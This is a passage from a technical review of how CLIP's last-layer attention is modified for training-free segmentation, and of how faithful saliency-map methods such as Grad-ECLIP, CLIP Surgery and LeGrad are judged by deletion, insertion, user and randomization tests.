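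Lan and colleagues found that the residual has very large values in a few channels, and that these channels are the same for most patches. Suppose the attention outputs at a dog patch and a grass patch are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which have a cosine of 0. If both patches also have a residual of (0, 0, 10), the cosine between their sums is 0.99. The first two channels still distinguish dog from grass, but small variations in the third can outweigh that difference.

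ClearCLIP therefore drops the last layer's residual connection and feed-forward network and uses query-query attention. *Pay Attention to Your Neighbours* (Hajimiri, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2024) presents NACLIP, which drops the same parts but uses key-key attention with extra weight on nearby patches. The table shows average mIoU in percent with ViT-B/16. The two columns differ in datasets and image size, so only numbers within a column are comparable.

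| Last-layer attention | Residual and feed-forward network | ClearCLIP's 5 datasets | NACLIP's 8 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key (original) | kept | 12.6 | 13.6 |
| Query-query | kept | 27.3 | – |
| Key-key | kept | – | 25.4 |
| Nearby patches only | kept | – | 25.9 |
| Key-key and nearby patches | kept | – | 27.9 |
| Query-query plus key-key (SCLIP) | kept | 35.2 | 38.2 |
| Query-key (original) | removed | 27.6 | 29.7 |
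| Query-query (ClearCLIP) | removed | 37.5 | – |
| Key-key and nearby patches (NACLIP) | removed | – | 39.4 |

The two teams' results agree closely. In ClearCLIP's column, changing only the attention weights adds 14.7 points, removing only the other parts adds 15.0, and doing both adds 24.9. In NACLIP's column, the gains are 14.3, 16.1 and 25.8. Each change adds about 15 points by itself but only about 10 when the other is already in place, so they partly fix the same problem.

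Most of the benefit of removing parts comes from removing the residual connection. With query-query attention, removing only the residual raises ClearCLIP's average from 27.3 to 33.7 percent, while removing only the feed-forward network lowers it to 25.9. Removing both gives 37.5. Lan and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward network becomes harmful once the residual is gone, because its input then differs greatly from what it received in training. These results are evidence against Li and colleagues' suspicion that CLIP's feed-forward networks push features toward the wrong labels.

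SCLIP seems to be an exception, because it keeps both parts and still does nearly as well as the methods that remove them. Lan and colleagues point out that SCLIP's attention weights sum to 2 instead of 1, so its attention output counts about twice as much relative to the residual. They tested this by multiplying the attention output by factors of up to 100, and segmentation improved as the factor grew for every type of attention they tried.

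SCLIP's own ablation makes this explanation less certain, because key-key attention alone scored 21.8 percent on COCO-Stuff, compared with 15.1 percent in NACLIP's test at the same image size. Wang and colleagues might have kept the doubled weight when they used one projection, which could explain the higher score. However, their formula for random matrices averages the attention maps, so those weights should sum to 1. A single random matrix still scored 20.6 percent.

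The length of the attention output also affects comparisons between value-value attention and the other types. Averaging unlike vectors gives a short vector (the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a length of 0.71), whereas averaging similar vectors preserves most of their length. Value-value attention averages similar values, and MaskCLIP uses only each patch's own value, so both produce longer outputs, which have more influence relative to the residual. When Lan and colleagues removed the residual and the feed-forward network on ViT-B/16, these two methods gained less than the other types. Value-value attention therefore probably looked special partly because its longer outputs implicitly weakened the residual.

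The residual is much larger in ViT-L/14. In this model, query-query or key-key attention did worse than CLIP's original attention when the rest of the layer was left intact. SCLIP averaged 23.6 percent on the five datasets with ViT-L/14, and ClearCLIP averaged 34.5 percent.

### Nearby patches

NACLIP's attention favors patches that are close together in the image. For patches at grid positions $r_i$ and $r_j$, the weights are

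$$b_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{k_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \exp\left(-\frac{\|r_i - r_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right)$$

with $\sigma = 5$. The second term is 1 for the patch itself, 0.61 for a patch five squares away and close to 0 for distant patches.

In the "nearby patches only" row of the table, Hajimiri and colleagues leave out the key-key term, so the weights don't depend on the picture. Despite the row's name, the weights are spread widely. By the formula, a patch gives itself only 1.5 times the weight it gives a patch five squares away, and at most 2.7 times the weight it gives any other patch. This averaging nearly doubles CLIP's mIoU and does slightly better than key-key attention.

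An average that ignores the picture can't work by linking patches that show the same thing, so the improvement must come largely from removing the query-key weights. A control experiment in SCLIP supports this. It kept CLIP's query-key attention but limited it to a window of 7 × 7 patches, and scored 28.1 percent on PASCAL VOC with a background class. NACLIP's blur scored 38.0 on the same dataset at the same image size. A 3 × 3 window reached 42.9, about the same as MaskCLIP's 43.4. The last layer's query-key weights therefore seem to be worse than weights that ignore the picture, which helps explain why so many different replacements work.

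Similarity between patches still helps after those weights are removed. In SCLIP's comparison over eight datasets, MaskCLIP averaged 30.3 percent and SCLIP 38.2 percent, a gap similar to CLIP Surgery's lead over MaskCLIP. Some of that gap may come from SCLIP's doubled weights. Smoothing over nearby patches has a smaller effect, by the cleanest estimate. Adding it to key-key attention raised NACLIP's average by 2.5 points.

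### Query-key attention from earlier layers

In *ResCLIP*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2024) noticed that query-key attention is still useful in CLIP's earlier layers, where a patch on a cat tends to attend to other parts of the cat. Their method averages the query-key attention maps of several such layers and mixes the result in equal parts with self-self attention in the last layer. It then makes a first segmentation and uses it to strengthen attention between patches with the same label, especially within one connected region.

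Adding attention from earlier layers to NACLIP raised mIoU from 79.7 to 85.5 percent on the VOC images without a background class. Adding only the feedback from the first segmentation raised it to 81.5 percent, and adding both raised it to 86.0 percent. Attention from layers 6 to 9 worked best. The full version gained much less on the other four datasets without a background class, adding only 0.4 to 1.6 points on each.

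This fits the idea that the last layer's patch queries are the problem because CLIP's training never used them, whereas patch queries in earlier layers do affect the score. But the earlier maps seem to work better as a supplement than as a replacement. When Wang and colleagues replaced the last layer's attention entirely with an earlier map, they got 41.5 to 43.0 percent on VOC with a background class using layer 1, 3 or 5, and only 21.9 percent using layer 7.

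More recent methods also take attention from outside CLIP. *Looking Beyond the Window* (2026) keeps CLIP's last-layer values but sets the attention weights with ProxyCLIP's proxy attention, which uses a separate vision model to identify which patches belong together. *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation in Remote Sensing via Hierarchical Attention Masking* (2026) works on aerial images and restricts attention mostly to related patches.

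The choice between query-query and key-key attention can still matter in a larger system. In the pipeline of *Direct Segmentation without Logits Optimization for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2026), the original attention averaged 36.2 percent over four datasets, query-query 39.1 and key-key 40.8. These differences are small next to the 15 points in the earlier table, probably because other parts of the pipeline already contribute much of its performance.

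Value-based methods are also still in use. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) uses MaskCLIP's value path as a reference. *Refining Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Regional Semantics and Visual Prototypes* (2026) replaces both the query and key projections in CLIP's ResNet pooling with the value projection.

### Combining modified attention with gradients

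GEM, SCLIP, ClearCLIP, NACLIP and ResCLIP all compute their maps in a forward pass. Adding gradients to these maps is difficult. In CLIP Surgery and GEM, the second path doesn't feed into CLIP's score, so the gradient of that score with respect to the new attention weights is zero. The gradient is also zero when a method changes only how patches attend in the last layer.

One way around this is to define a new score on the modified path and backpropagate from it, but the map then explains the new score instead of the original. Another is to change the attention the class token uses, as Grad-ECLIP does when it merges the heads, but the gradient is then computed on an altered model. *MaskInversion* (2024) avoids both problems by applying LeGrad to the last layer's ordinary attention map, but it doesn't get the benefits of self-self attention.

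VideoGEM, which adapts GEM to find actions in videos, uses information from CLIP's real image vector without gradients. It gives each of the last few layers a weight that depends on the text. To set the weights, Vogel and colleagues subtract a layer's contribution from the original class token and measure the cosine between the remainder and the text. The lower this cosine, the more the layer's self-self attention counts in the map. The weights link the map to the features behind CLIP's score, but the modified attention still determines which patches stand out within each layer.

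## Do cleaner maps explain CLIP more faithfully?

Most evaluations of modified attention measure how well a map finds objects. Researchers disagree about whether such a map also explains CLIP's score. Zhao and colleagues, who developed Grad-ECLIP, object that CLIP Surgery changes the model's structure, and that a map made in a forward pass alone may show features that did not affect the score. Li and colleagues, who developed CLIP Surgery, say that it does explain the original CLIP, because it copies all of CLIP's parameters and requires no training. They contrast it with methods such as ECLIP, which add trained layers.

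### What each method changes

A model can keep the same parameters and still compute something different. For example, doubling 1 and then adding 3 gives 5, but adding 3 before doubling gives 8, with the same parameters. CLIP Surgery likewise reuses CLIP's weights in an arrangement that CLIP never runs.

CLIP Surgery leaves CLIP's score unchanged because the original path runs as before. The unchanged score is no evidence that the map is faithful, because the map comes from the second path. Replacing every vector in that path with random numbers would not change the score either. Zhao and colleagues are right about this part.

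Their complaint about changed structure also applies to Grad-ECLIP, which merges the attention heads and replaces the softmax weights. In one of Cui and Fan's examples, merging the heads halved the score of a matching pair.

| | CLIP Surgery | Grad-ECLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | CLIP's own | CLIP's own |
| Change to attention | Value-value attention in a second path | Heads merged; loosened weights in the map |
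| Score returned while making the map | CLIP's own | That of the altered model |
| Can the mapped vectors affect CLIP's score? | No | Yes, through the class token's attention |

Grad-ECLIP is more closely tied to the score, but its construction doesn't guarantee a faithful map either. Deletion and insertion tests can assess faithfulness regardless of how a map was made. As long as ordinary CLIP does the scoring, a map from an altered model can pass by ranking the regions well. The same tests could show how merging the heads affects faithfulness, but Zhao and colleagues compare the merged and unmerged versions using example maps.

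### The comparison on ImageNet

Zhao and colleagues ran both tests on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with OpenAI's ViT-B/16. Their comparison includes M2IB, which searches for a compressed version of the image features that still matches the text. They criticize M2IB for depending on several settings that the user has to choose. The table shows results for top-1 accuracy. The text is the true class in every column except the last.

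| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | IMD | IMD, predicted class as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 | – |
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | −0.128 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 | −0.099 |
| M2IB | 0.363 | 0.335 | −0.028 | −0.029 |
| CheferCAM (GAME) | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 | −0.007 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 | 0.039 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 | 0.051 |
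| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 | 0.113 |

Grad-ECLIP's IMD is almost twice that of CLIP Surgery. Nearly all of the difference comes from deletion, since their insertion scores are almost the same.

Zhao and colleagues excluded RISE, the method that averages randomly masked copies of the image, from the table because it is slow and treats the model as a black box. It would have been a useful comparison because it runs CLIP without changing anything inside it. In the example maps, they judged RISE the worst of the methods at explaining CLIP.

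They also timed each method on one graphics card:

| Method | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.011 |
| Raw attention, MaskCLIP | 0.012 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.017 |
| CheferCAM | 0.023 |
| Rollout | 0.030 |
| M2IB | 0.58 |
| CLIP Surgery | 2.94 |
| RISE | 6.24 |

At these speeds, making 50,000 maps takes about 41 hours with CLIP Surgery and 87 with RISE, so testing RISE would have been slow but possible. CLIP Surgery takes surprisingly long for a method that needs no backward pass. Much of that time may go into encoding text, because it compares several labels and Li and colleagues average 85 prompt templates for each. If so, storing the text vectors would make it much faster on a large set of images.

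### Why a map that fills the object does worse on deletion

The localization results look different. Zhao and colleagues measured them on the 12,419 outlined photographs of ImageNet-S. All values are in percent.

| Method | Pointing game | Heat inside the object | Average precision | Overlap with the outline (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 12.2 | 13.2 | 28.8 | 0.1 |
| Rollout | 13.8 | 28.4 | 33.5 | 1.1 |
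| Grad-CAM | 18.5 | 31.5 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| M2IB | 26.4 | 35.6 | 40.0 | 14.7 |
| CheferCAM | 47.1 | 44.4 | 40.7 | 8.9 |
| MaskCLIP | 40.4 | 14.1 | 45.6 | 24.8 |
| CLIP Surgery | 57.6 | 39.8 | 46.1 | 34.7 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 89.0 | 60.0 | 56.6 | 28.7 |

CLIP Surgery's maps have the best overlap, but their hottest point misses the object in more than 40% of images. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the maps giving nearly the same high value to the whole object.

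Suppose a photograph has eight patches, four on a dog and four on grass. CLIP gives the right answer only when the head and at least two other dog patches are visible. Here are two possible maps:

| | Head | Back | Legs | Tail | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked map | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Flat map | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0 |

With the peaked map, the deletion test removes the head first, so CLIP is wrong at all four steps and its average accuracy is 0. With the flat map, the test removes the back first. CLIP is still right after that step but wrong once the legs are removed, so its average is 0.25. In the insertion test, three steps restore the head and two other dog patches with either map, so both average 0.5. The peaked map therefore has an IMD of 0.50 and the flat one 0.25.

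At a threshold of 0.5, however, the flat map covers exactly the dog, so its IoU is 1. The peaked map covers only the head, so its IoU is 0.25. In this toy image, as in the real results, the flat map ties on insertion, loses on deletion and wins on overlap. The tie depends on the rule that CLIP needs several parts of the dog at once. If each patch added to the score independently, the flat map would lose on insertion too.

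A small change can also make a flat map fail the pointing game, because many of its patches are close to the maximum. If one grass patch became slightly hotter than the dog's back, the map would miss the dog, although its IoU would fall only to 0.8.

The pointing game ranks the eight methods in almost the same order as IMD on ImageNet, with only MaskCLIP and CheferCAM swapping places. On these photographs, methods that find the object more reliably also tend to be more faithful. This is plausible for images with one main object, since CLIP probably relies mostly on that object to name it.

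### Captions and crowded scenes

The link is weaker on COCO, where Zhao and colleagues used full captions and measured how often CLIP still ranked the correct match first. The table shows the IMD for image explanations.

| Method | Finding the image | Finding the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.046 | −0.038 |
| Rollout | −0.065 | −0.052 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.069 | −0.101 |
| M2IB | −0.033 | 0.000 |
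| CheferCAM | −0.017 | 0.012 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| CLIP Surgery | −0.037 | −0.061 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.033 | 0.051 |
| Grad-ECLIP with $\lambda_i = 1$ | 0.001 | −0.009 |

On captions, CLIP Surgery drops below MaskCLIP, CheferCAM and M2IB. When CLIP has to find the caption for an image, CLIP Surgery does worse than even raw attention, which gives the same map for every caption. So although its maps have the best overlap on ImageNet-S, they are a poor guide to which pixels matter for matching a caption. Part of the reason may be that a caption doesn't come with a list of alternative labels, so CLIP Surgery can only subtract the response to an empty text.

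The last row helps separate the effect of the gradient from that of the loosened weight. With $\lambda_i = 1$, Grad-ECLIP is nearly the same as MaskCLIP apart from the gradient. On ImageNet, this variant has an IMD of 0.118, far above MaskCLIP's 0.049, so the gradient seems to help. On COCO, MaskCLIP does better than the variant on both tasks. Multiplying a MaskCLIP map by the loosened weight would show whether the gradient adds anything on COCO.

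### How far to trust these results

Zhao and colleagues compared their own method with baselines they configured themselves. This matters most for methods with many versions. For example, their Grad-CAM baseline uses the raw cosine as its target, while Lin and colleagues gained about nine points of mIoU on another dataset by adding competing texts. Better-tuned baselines might narrow some of the gaps.

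The reported significance tests are less informative than they look. They compare the two best methods in each column with a paired t-test, which pairs their accuracies at each step. The ImageNet test therefore has 100 pairs, one per step, rather than 50,000, one per image. Neighboring steps differ by only 0.5 percent of the pixels, so they aren't independent, and a low p-value mainly means that one method's accuracy curve stays above the other's.

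This weakness hardly affects the main ImageNet result. With 50,000 images, an accuracy of around 30 percent has a standard error of about 0.002, while the IMD gap between Grad-ECLIP and CLIP Surgery is 0.067. It matters more in the test of word explanations, which has only five pairs because it removes or restores five words one at a time.

Grad-ECLIP's two IMD values also appear to be swapped in the table for that test. The table lists 0.076 for finding the image and 0.030 for finding the caption, but subtracting deletion from insertion in the same table gives about 0.03 and 0.08, and the ablation over layers lists 0.0296 and 0.0766. M2IB's IMD values don't match its insertion and deletion scores either. Grad-ECLIP still comes first after the correction, but its lead over CheferCAM for finding the image shrinks from 0.070 to about 0.02.

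### The user study

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the maps help people predict CLIP's behavior. They showed 34 participants an image with two captions and asked which caption CLIP would score higher. Each person answered five questions without explanations, then five with Grad-ECLIP's. Accuracy rose from 67.6 percent (115 of 170 answers) to 80.0 percent (136 of 170).

This is a good kind of test because someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it does. The researchers also rotated the images so that each appeared equally often with and without explanations. But they always showed the explanations second, to keep the maps from influencing the first set of answers, so practice could account for some or all of the improvement. By the second set, participants had answered five questions and seen two rounds of examples with CLIP's scores. A control group that never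 received explanations would have shown how much people improve without them.

The reported result is t(33) = 1.904 with p = 0.032, which matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.066, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The study didn't include maps from other methods, so it doesn't show whether Grad-ECLIP's maps help more than CLIP Surgery's would.

### What deletion and insertion leave out

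Both tests depend only on the order of the pixels when ranked by value, as Schinagl and colleagues point out. Squaring every value can therefore make a map look much cleaner without making it more faithful by these measures.

Schinagl and colleagues go further and train a network to produce maps that score well on smoothed versions of the two tests. They rank blocks of pixels during training, because a network that ranked single pixels could learn to exploit fine patterns that disrupt the classifier. A map can therefore score well by highlighting a model's weak points instead of the evidence the model normally uses. Their maps follow object outlines closely, but the network that produces them is built on DINOv3, a separate vision model, so the neat outlines may come more from DINOv3 than from the classifier.

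On ImageNet, the test of Grad-ECLIP also measures something different from what the map explains. The map explains the cosine for one text, while the test measures whether that cosine is higher than the cosines for 999 other texts. Removing a region might lower the cosine for "dog" considerably without changing the predicted label, if the other cosines also fall.

How pixels are removed can matter even more. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven heat-map methods on a Transformer that classifies breast MRI scans in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. They either replaced patches with extreme dark or bright values or the scan's lowest intensity, or used attention masking, which removes a patch from the model's computation.

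With the dark replacement, the class-specific methods had deletion scores between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random order had 0.355, so almost any map would look useless on that test. With attention masking, the random order scored 0.512 and the two best methods 0.336. Poolpol and colleagues also report that the leading method changed with the replacement, but this finding is weaker than the change in the gap between good maps and random order, because the top two methods' confidence intervals overlapped. The tables for CLIP don't include a random order, so it is hard to say how bad an IMD of −0.134 is.

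The MRI study also found that some methods have an advantage because their maps are specific to the class being explained. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all classes, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the 0.407 for plain last-layer attention. Raw attention and Rollout have the same disadvantage in the CLIP comparison because neither uses the text, so their low scores don't necessarily mean that attention weights are uninformative.

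These numbers show how easily a test can hide or exaggerate differences between methods. But they come from one classifier with 57 percent accuracy on 116 test scans, so the methods may rank differently on CLIP.

### Why scores from different papers don't combine

Zhao and colleagues didn't include LeGrad, and the LeGrad experiments didn't include Grad-ECLIP. It is tempting to rank them by combining tables, but methods that appear in several papers show why this doesn't work. Here are their overlap scores on three sets of outlined ImageNet photographs, all for ViT-B/16 and in percent:

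| Method | Zhao and colleagues | Bousselham and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.1 | 43.8 | – |
| Rollout | 1.1 | 40.6 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 12.5 | 44.5 | 28.6 |
| CheferCAM | 8.9 | 47.5 | 43.4 |
| LeGrad | – | 58.7 | – |
| CLIP Surgery | 34.7 | – | 62.4 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 28.7 | – | – |

Raw attention's score rises from almost nothing to 43.8, which is higher than Grad-ECLIP's score in the first column. The images and trained weights differ, but they can hardly explain such a large gap. The gap would make sense if one paper averaged the overlap for the object with the overlap for the background. If the object filled a fifth of the picture, an almost blank map would then score about 0 for the object and 80 for the background, for an average of 40.

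Faithfulness scores from different papers also can't be compared directly. Schinagl and colleagues report a gap of 0.195 between Grad-CAM's insertion and deletion scores, using the true class on a supervised ViT-B/16. This is the smallest gap in their table, but it is larger than the 0.137 that Zhao and colleagues report for Grad-ECLIP on CLIP. Schinagl and colleagues tracked the probability of one class over the whole image and averaged over three kinds of replacement pixels, whereas Zhao and colleagues tracked accuracy over half the image.

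Stopping the curves halfway changes the IMD's scale, so a random map no longer scores 0. Suppose accuracy grows in proportion to the visible part of the image, up to 0.6. With a random order, complete deletion and insertion curves both average 0.3, so the IMD is 0. If the curves stop at half the image, deletion averages 0.45 and insertion 0.15, so the same map gets an IMD of −0.30, which would be very poor on the complete curves.

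Even the ranking of two methods can change from one test to another. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Rollout had a slightly higher IMD than raw attention on ImageNet, but raw attention did better on COCO. Raw attention also did better in both of the erasing tests that Bousselham and colleagues ran on OpenCLIP. CheferCAM results are also harder to compare because some versions use every layer and others use only the last.

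### Tests by other teams

Schinagl and colleagues independently tested LeGrad on their supervised classifier. LeGrad's insertion score was 0.373 above its deletion score, a much better result than Grad-CAM's. A slower method that removes groups of patch tokens and records the effect did better still, with a difference of 0.464. This confirms that LeGrad works reasonably well on a vision Transformer, but doesn't show that it does on CLIP.

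Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Grad-ECLIP as a baseline on CLIP's ViT-L/14 in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*. Their approach builds on greedy search, which divides the image into 64 regions and starts with all of them hidden. It tries revealing each region, keeps the one that raises the score most, and repeats until all the regions are ranked. They describe search methods as "much stronger than non-search baselines", which include Grad-ECLIP and RISE.

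If that holds, Grad-ECLIP leaves considerable room for improvement, even though it leads the comparison by Zhao and colleagues. But greedy search has an advantage here because it chooses regions by nearly the same measure used to score them. It is also slow because it runs CLIP about 4,100 times per image.

A high insertion score doesn't mean that a map has found the only set of regions CLIP could rely on, because quite different rankings can apparently score almost equally well. In an ablation by Gu and colleagues on 100 correctly classified images, ordinary greedy search had an insertion score of 0.839, while searches that began from a randomly chosen set of regions still scored between 0.825 and 0.827. Deletion separated these rankings more clearly, with scores of 0.108 for ordinary search and 0.129 to 0.143 for the random starts.

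*Quantifying Explanation Sensitivity in CLIP*, an undergraduate thesis by Calixto (2025), compares Grad-ECLIP and CLIP Surgery directly, but on stability rather than faithfulness. Calixto made small changes to images and measured how much the maps from nine methods changed. Grad-ECLIP and CLIP Surgery were among the more stable methods, while RISE and self-attention maps varied considerably.

Stability is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a map that always highlighted the center would be perfectly stable and explain nothing. If a small change to the image alters what CLIP relies on, a faithful map should change too. RISE is also at a disadvantage because its masks are random, so two runs on the same image can give different maps.

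### Randomizing the model

Another kind of check changes the model instead of the image. A parameter-randomization check replaces the trained weights with random numbers and makes the map again. If the map looks the same, it can't be showing what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced such tests for heat maps in 2018, and Poolpol and colleagues cite their finding that some methods' maps barely change when a model's parameters or labels are changed.

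The entropy weight in MedGrad E-CLIP, the version of Grad-ECLIP for skin photographs, would fail this check because it comes from the photograph alone. The gradient part of the map should still change.

Replacing the learned query and key projections in SCLIP's modified attention with one random matrix barely lowered its segmentation score. Because the maps stay nearly as good without the learned projections, they can't show much about how CLIP uses those projections to divide the class token's attention. They can still show what the patch tokens contain, because the experiment kept CLIP's other trained weights.

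Grad-ECLIP uses the learned queries and keys in both the altered attention and the loosened weight, so randomizing them should change its map. That change would show that the map depends on them, but not that the loosened weight represents their effect correctly, because a different formula using the same queries and keys would also respond to randomization.

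## Do the maps depend on the text, and on which words?

If someone asks for a CLIP map of "cat" on a photograph of a dog in a field, the score is lower than for "dog", but the method still returns a map, and the most strongly highlighted region may well be the dog. Raw attention and Rollout produce the same map for both words because they never use the text. For methods that do use the text, there must be another reason why the dog is highlighted.

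*Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) calls such highlights "explanation hallucination" and proposes one geometric cause for them across several methods, including Grad-CAM, CheferCAM and LeGrad.

### How the dog gets into the map for "cat"

Write $M(t)$ for the map of a text vector $t$ of length 1. The argument assumes that the map is linear in $t$, so that the map for a sum of two vectors is the sum of their maps. The dot product between a patch and a text has this property. One can split the vector for "cat" into a part that points along "dog" and a remainder $t_\perp$ at right angles to it, and linearity then splits the map in the same way:

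$$t_{\text{cat}} = \cos\theta\; t_{\text{dog}} + t_\perp \quad\Rightarrow\quad M(t_{\text{cat}}) = \cos\theta\; M(t_{\text{dog}}) + M(t_\perp)$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two text vectors. The map for "cat" therefore contains the map for "dog", scaled by the cosine. Bilgiç and colleagues call this term the ghost signal. It disappears only if the cosine is zero. Across CLIP's text vectors for all 499,500 pairs of ImageNet class names, the lowest cosine was 0.10 and the mean was 0.59.

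Much of that 0.59 may have little to do with meaning. If all text vectors share a component, even unrelated names have a high cosine similarity, and the map for "teapot" also faintly highlights the dog. Feature surgery is another way to subtract this shared component.

Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 makes the trace of one word's map in another's look stronger than it is. If the cosine between the text embeddings for "cat" and "dog" is 0.6, and the rest of the "cat" embedding adds nothing to the map, the map for "cat" is the map for "dog" at 60 percent strength. After rescaling, the two maps look identical.

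### What the remainder can do

The equation holds for any two texts, so the equation alone doesn't determine whether the dog will be hot in the map for "cat". Suppose the dog patch has a heat of 0.30 for "dog" and the cosine is 0.6. The ghost then contributes 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18. If the remainder contributes −0.15, the patch's heat for "cat" is only 0.03. A negative remainder is plausible here because $t_\perp$ contains whatever distinguishes "cat" from "dog". The remainder could also put heat on the dog when the cosine is zero.

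Bilgiç and colleagues tested whether a higher cosine goes with more heat in the map for an absent object. The correlation was 0.35 for Grad-CAM, 0.23 for AttentionCAM, 0.22 for LeGrad and 0.18 for CheferCAM. These correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the cosine accounts for only about 3 to 12 percent of the variation in heat, which is weak support for the claim that it directly controls the problem.

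Linearity also fails once a method sets negative values to zero. Suppose a map adds up two heads after removing negative values:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Heat after removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| Remainder | −0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "cat" (0.6 × "dog" + remainder) | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The linear rule predicts a heat of 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.50 = 0.80 for "cat", about three times the true value. CheferCAM complicates this further because it multiplies across layers. If the ghost has 60 percent strength in each of two layers, its strength along a route through both is only 36 percent.

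The paper's appendix acknowledges both problems and argues that linearity is still a good approximation for small changes to the text vector. Its list of exceptions should include Grad-CAM and LeGrad, which also set negative values to zero in their usual form. The paper's formulas for these two methods leave out that step.

### Projecting out other texts

The proposed remedy, orthogonal semantic projection (OSP), changes the text vector before any method makes a map:

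1. Collect a list of other texts and drop any that are too similar to the target.
2. Pick the text whose vector has the largest dot product, positive or negative, with what is left of the target's vector.
3. Remove from the target's vector everything that the texts picked so far can account for.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, rescale the remainder to length 1 and use it in place of the text vector.

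For example, let "dog" be (1, 0) and "cat" be (0.6, 0.8). Projecting "dog" out of "cat" leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) after rescaling. The dot product of "cat" with a patch whose vector is (1, 0) falls from 0.6 to 0. Removing just this one text turns the "cat" vector by 37 degrees, which may be too large a change for the linear approximation.

In the main experiment, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote 40 concepts for each class: 15 that look similar, 15 that often appear in the same photographs and 10 that are broader or narrower terms. The table shows the results for CLIP on ImageNet-Segmentation, before and after OSP. (By the paper's formula, its AttentionCAM is CheferCAM restricted to the last layer, which differs from the version described earlier.)

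| Method | mIoU, correct text | mIoU, absent object | AUROC | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.68 → 51.43 | 33.83 → 34.23 | 65.39 → 71.82 | 3.96 → 5.08 |
| AttentionCAM | 40.14 → 47.96 | 33.34 → 36.63 | 52.68 → 67.73 | 0.59 → 2.60 |
| CheferCAM | 48.71 → 51.32 | 44.88 → 42.99 | 77.63 → 80.14 | 5.22 → 5.68 |
| LeGrad | 58.66 → 61.33 | 40.88 → 40.74 | 79.62 → 80.64 | 6.60 → 6.59 |

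The third column measures how well the map for an absent object overlaps the object actually in the image, so it should fall, but it rises for two of the four methods. Before OSP, CheferCAM's maps overlapped the object almost as well with a wrong text (44.88) as with the right one (48.71). This fits the earlier sign that its maps depend more on the attention weights than on the text.

Part of the gain in mIoU may come from the threshold. Bilgiç and colleagues searched on 20 images to choose the threshold and other settings for each method with OSP. The thresholds for these four methods were between 0.1 and 0.4. The baselines probably used 0.5, since LeGrad's 58.66 is exactly what its developers reported at that threshold. A lower threshold marks more of the image, which could also explain why the overlap for absent objects sometimes rises.

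AUROC doesn't need a threshold. It measures how often a pixel on the object in the correct map is hotter than a pixel that should be cold, either off the object in the same map or anywhere in the map for an absent object. This rewards both outlining the object and responding to the text. If an object filled a quarter of the image, a method that outlined it perfectly but ignored the text would have an AUROC of 93 percent, higher than any value in the table. Some of the improvement in AUROC may therefore come from better outlines.

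The gains are also largest for the weakest methods. With a list of ImageNet class names instead of Gemini's concepts, AttentionCAM's AUROC rose by 22.5 points, but LeGrad's fell by 2.1. On COCO, LeGrad's AUROC with CLIP fell for three of the four kinds of list. OSP did not change LeGrad's faithfulness in the insertion and deletion tests, which kept the original text vectors for scoring.

### When a highlight for an absent object is correct

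A map for "cat" that highlights a dog can be a good explanation. Suppose the cosine for "cat" is 0.22 on the photograph and drops to 0.17 when someone paints over the dog. The dog then raises the score for "cat", perhaps because CLIP represents both as furry animals, and a faithful map should highlight it. The low score suggests that there is no cat, but stretching the map removes that information.

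OSP replaces the text vector with one that no text produced, so its map explains the cosine between the image and that new vector. This can be useful for finding what is specific to "cat" compared with other texts. But like the softmax target for Grad-CAM, it doesn't explain why the image scored 0.22.

The paper's formal definition of hallucination is stricter than its examples suggest. A map qualifies only if the average heat for the absent object is at least as high as for the present one. A map that merely copies the one for "dog" at 60 percent strength wouldn't qualify, however similar the two look after rescaling.

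Bilgiç and colleagues also ran a user study in which 200 people saw a map without its text and guessed which of two objects in the image it was for, or answered "none of them". OSP improved their accuracy. In this study, OSP's lists contained only the two objects in the image and one absent object, so the method removed the competing answers from the text vector before people chose between them. The result shows that OSP makes maps for different texts easier to tell apart, but not that it makes them more faithful to CLIP.

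### Single words and captions

The text can also affect a map in the intended way, and verbs are a good test because they don't name an object. In examples from Zhao and colleagues, Grad-ECLIP's map for "holding" centers on a person's hands, and its map for "standing" centers on the legs. The "standing" map also highlights sticks in the snow. The researchers suggest that CLIP may represent the sticks as standing too. On the same images, the MaskCLIP and M2IB maps for the verbs didn't highlight anything sensible.

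They also used the maps to see which features CLIP associates with a word. For "banana", the map highlighted the yellow color in an ordinary photograph, the curve in a pencil sketch, and the color rather than the black outlines in a colored drawing. They infer that CLIP relies more on color than on shape when both are available. Recoloring the banana and measuring the change in score could test this more directly.

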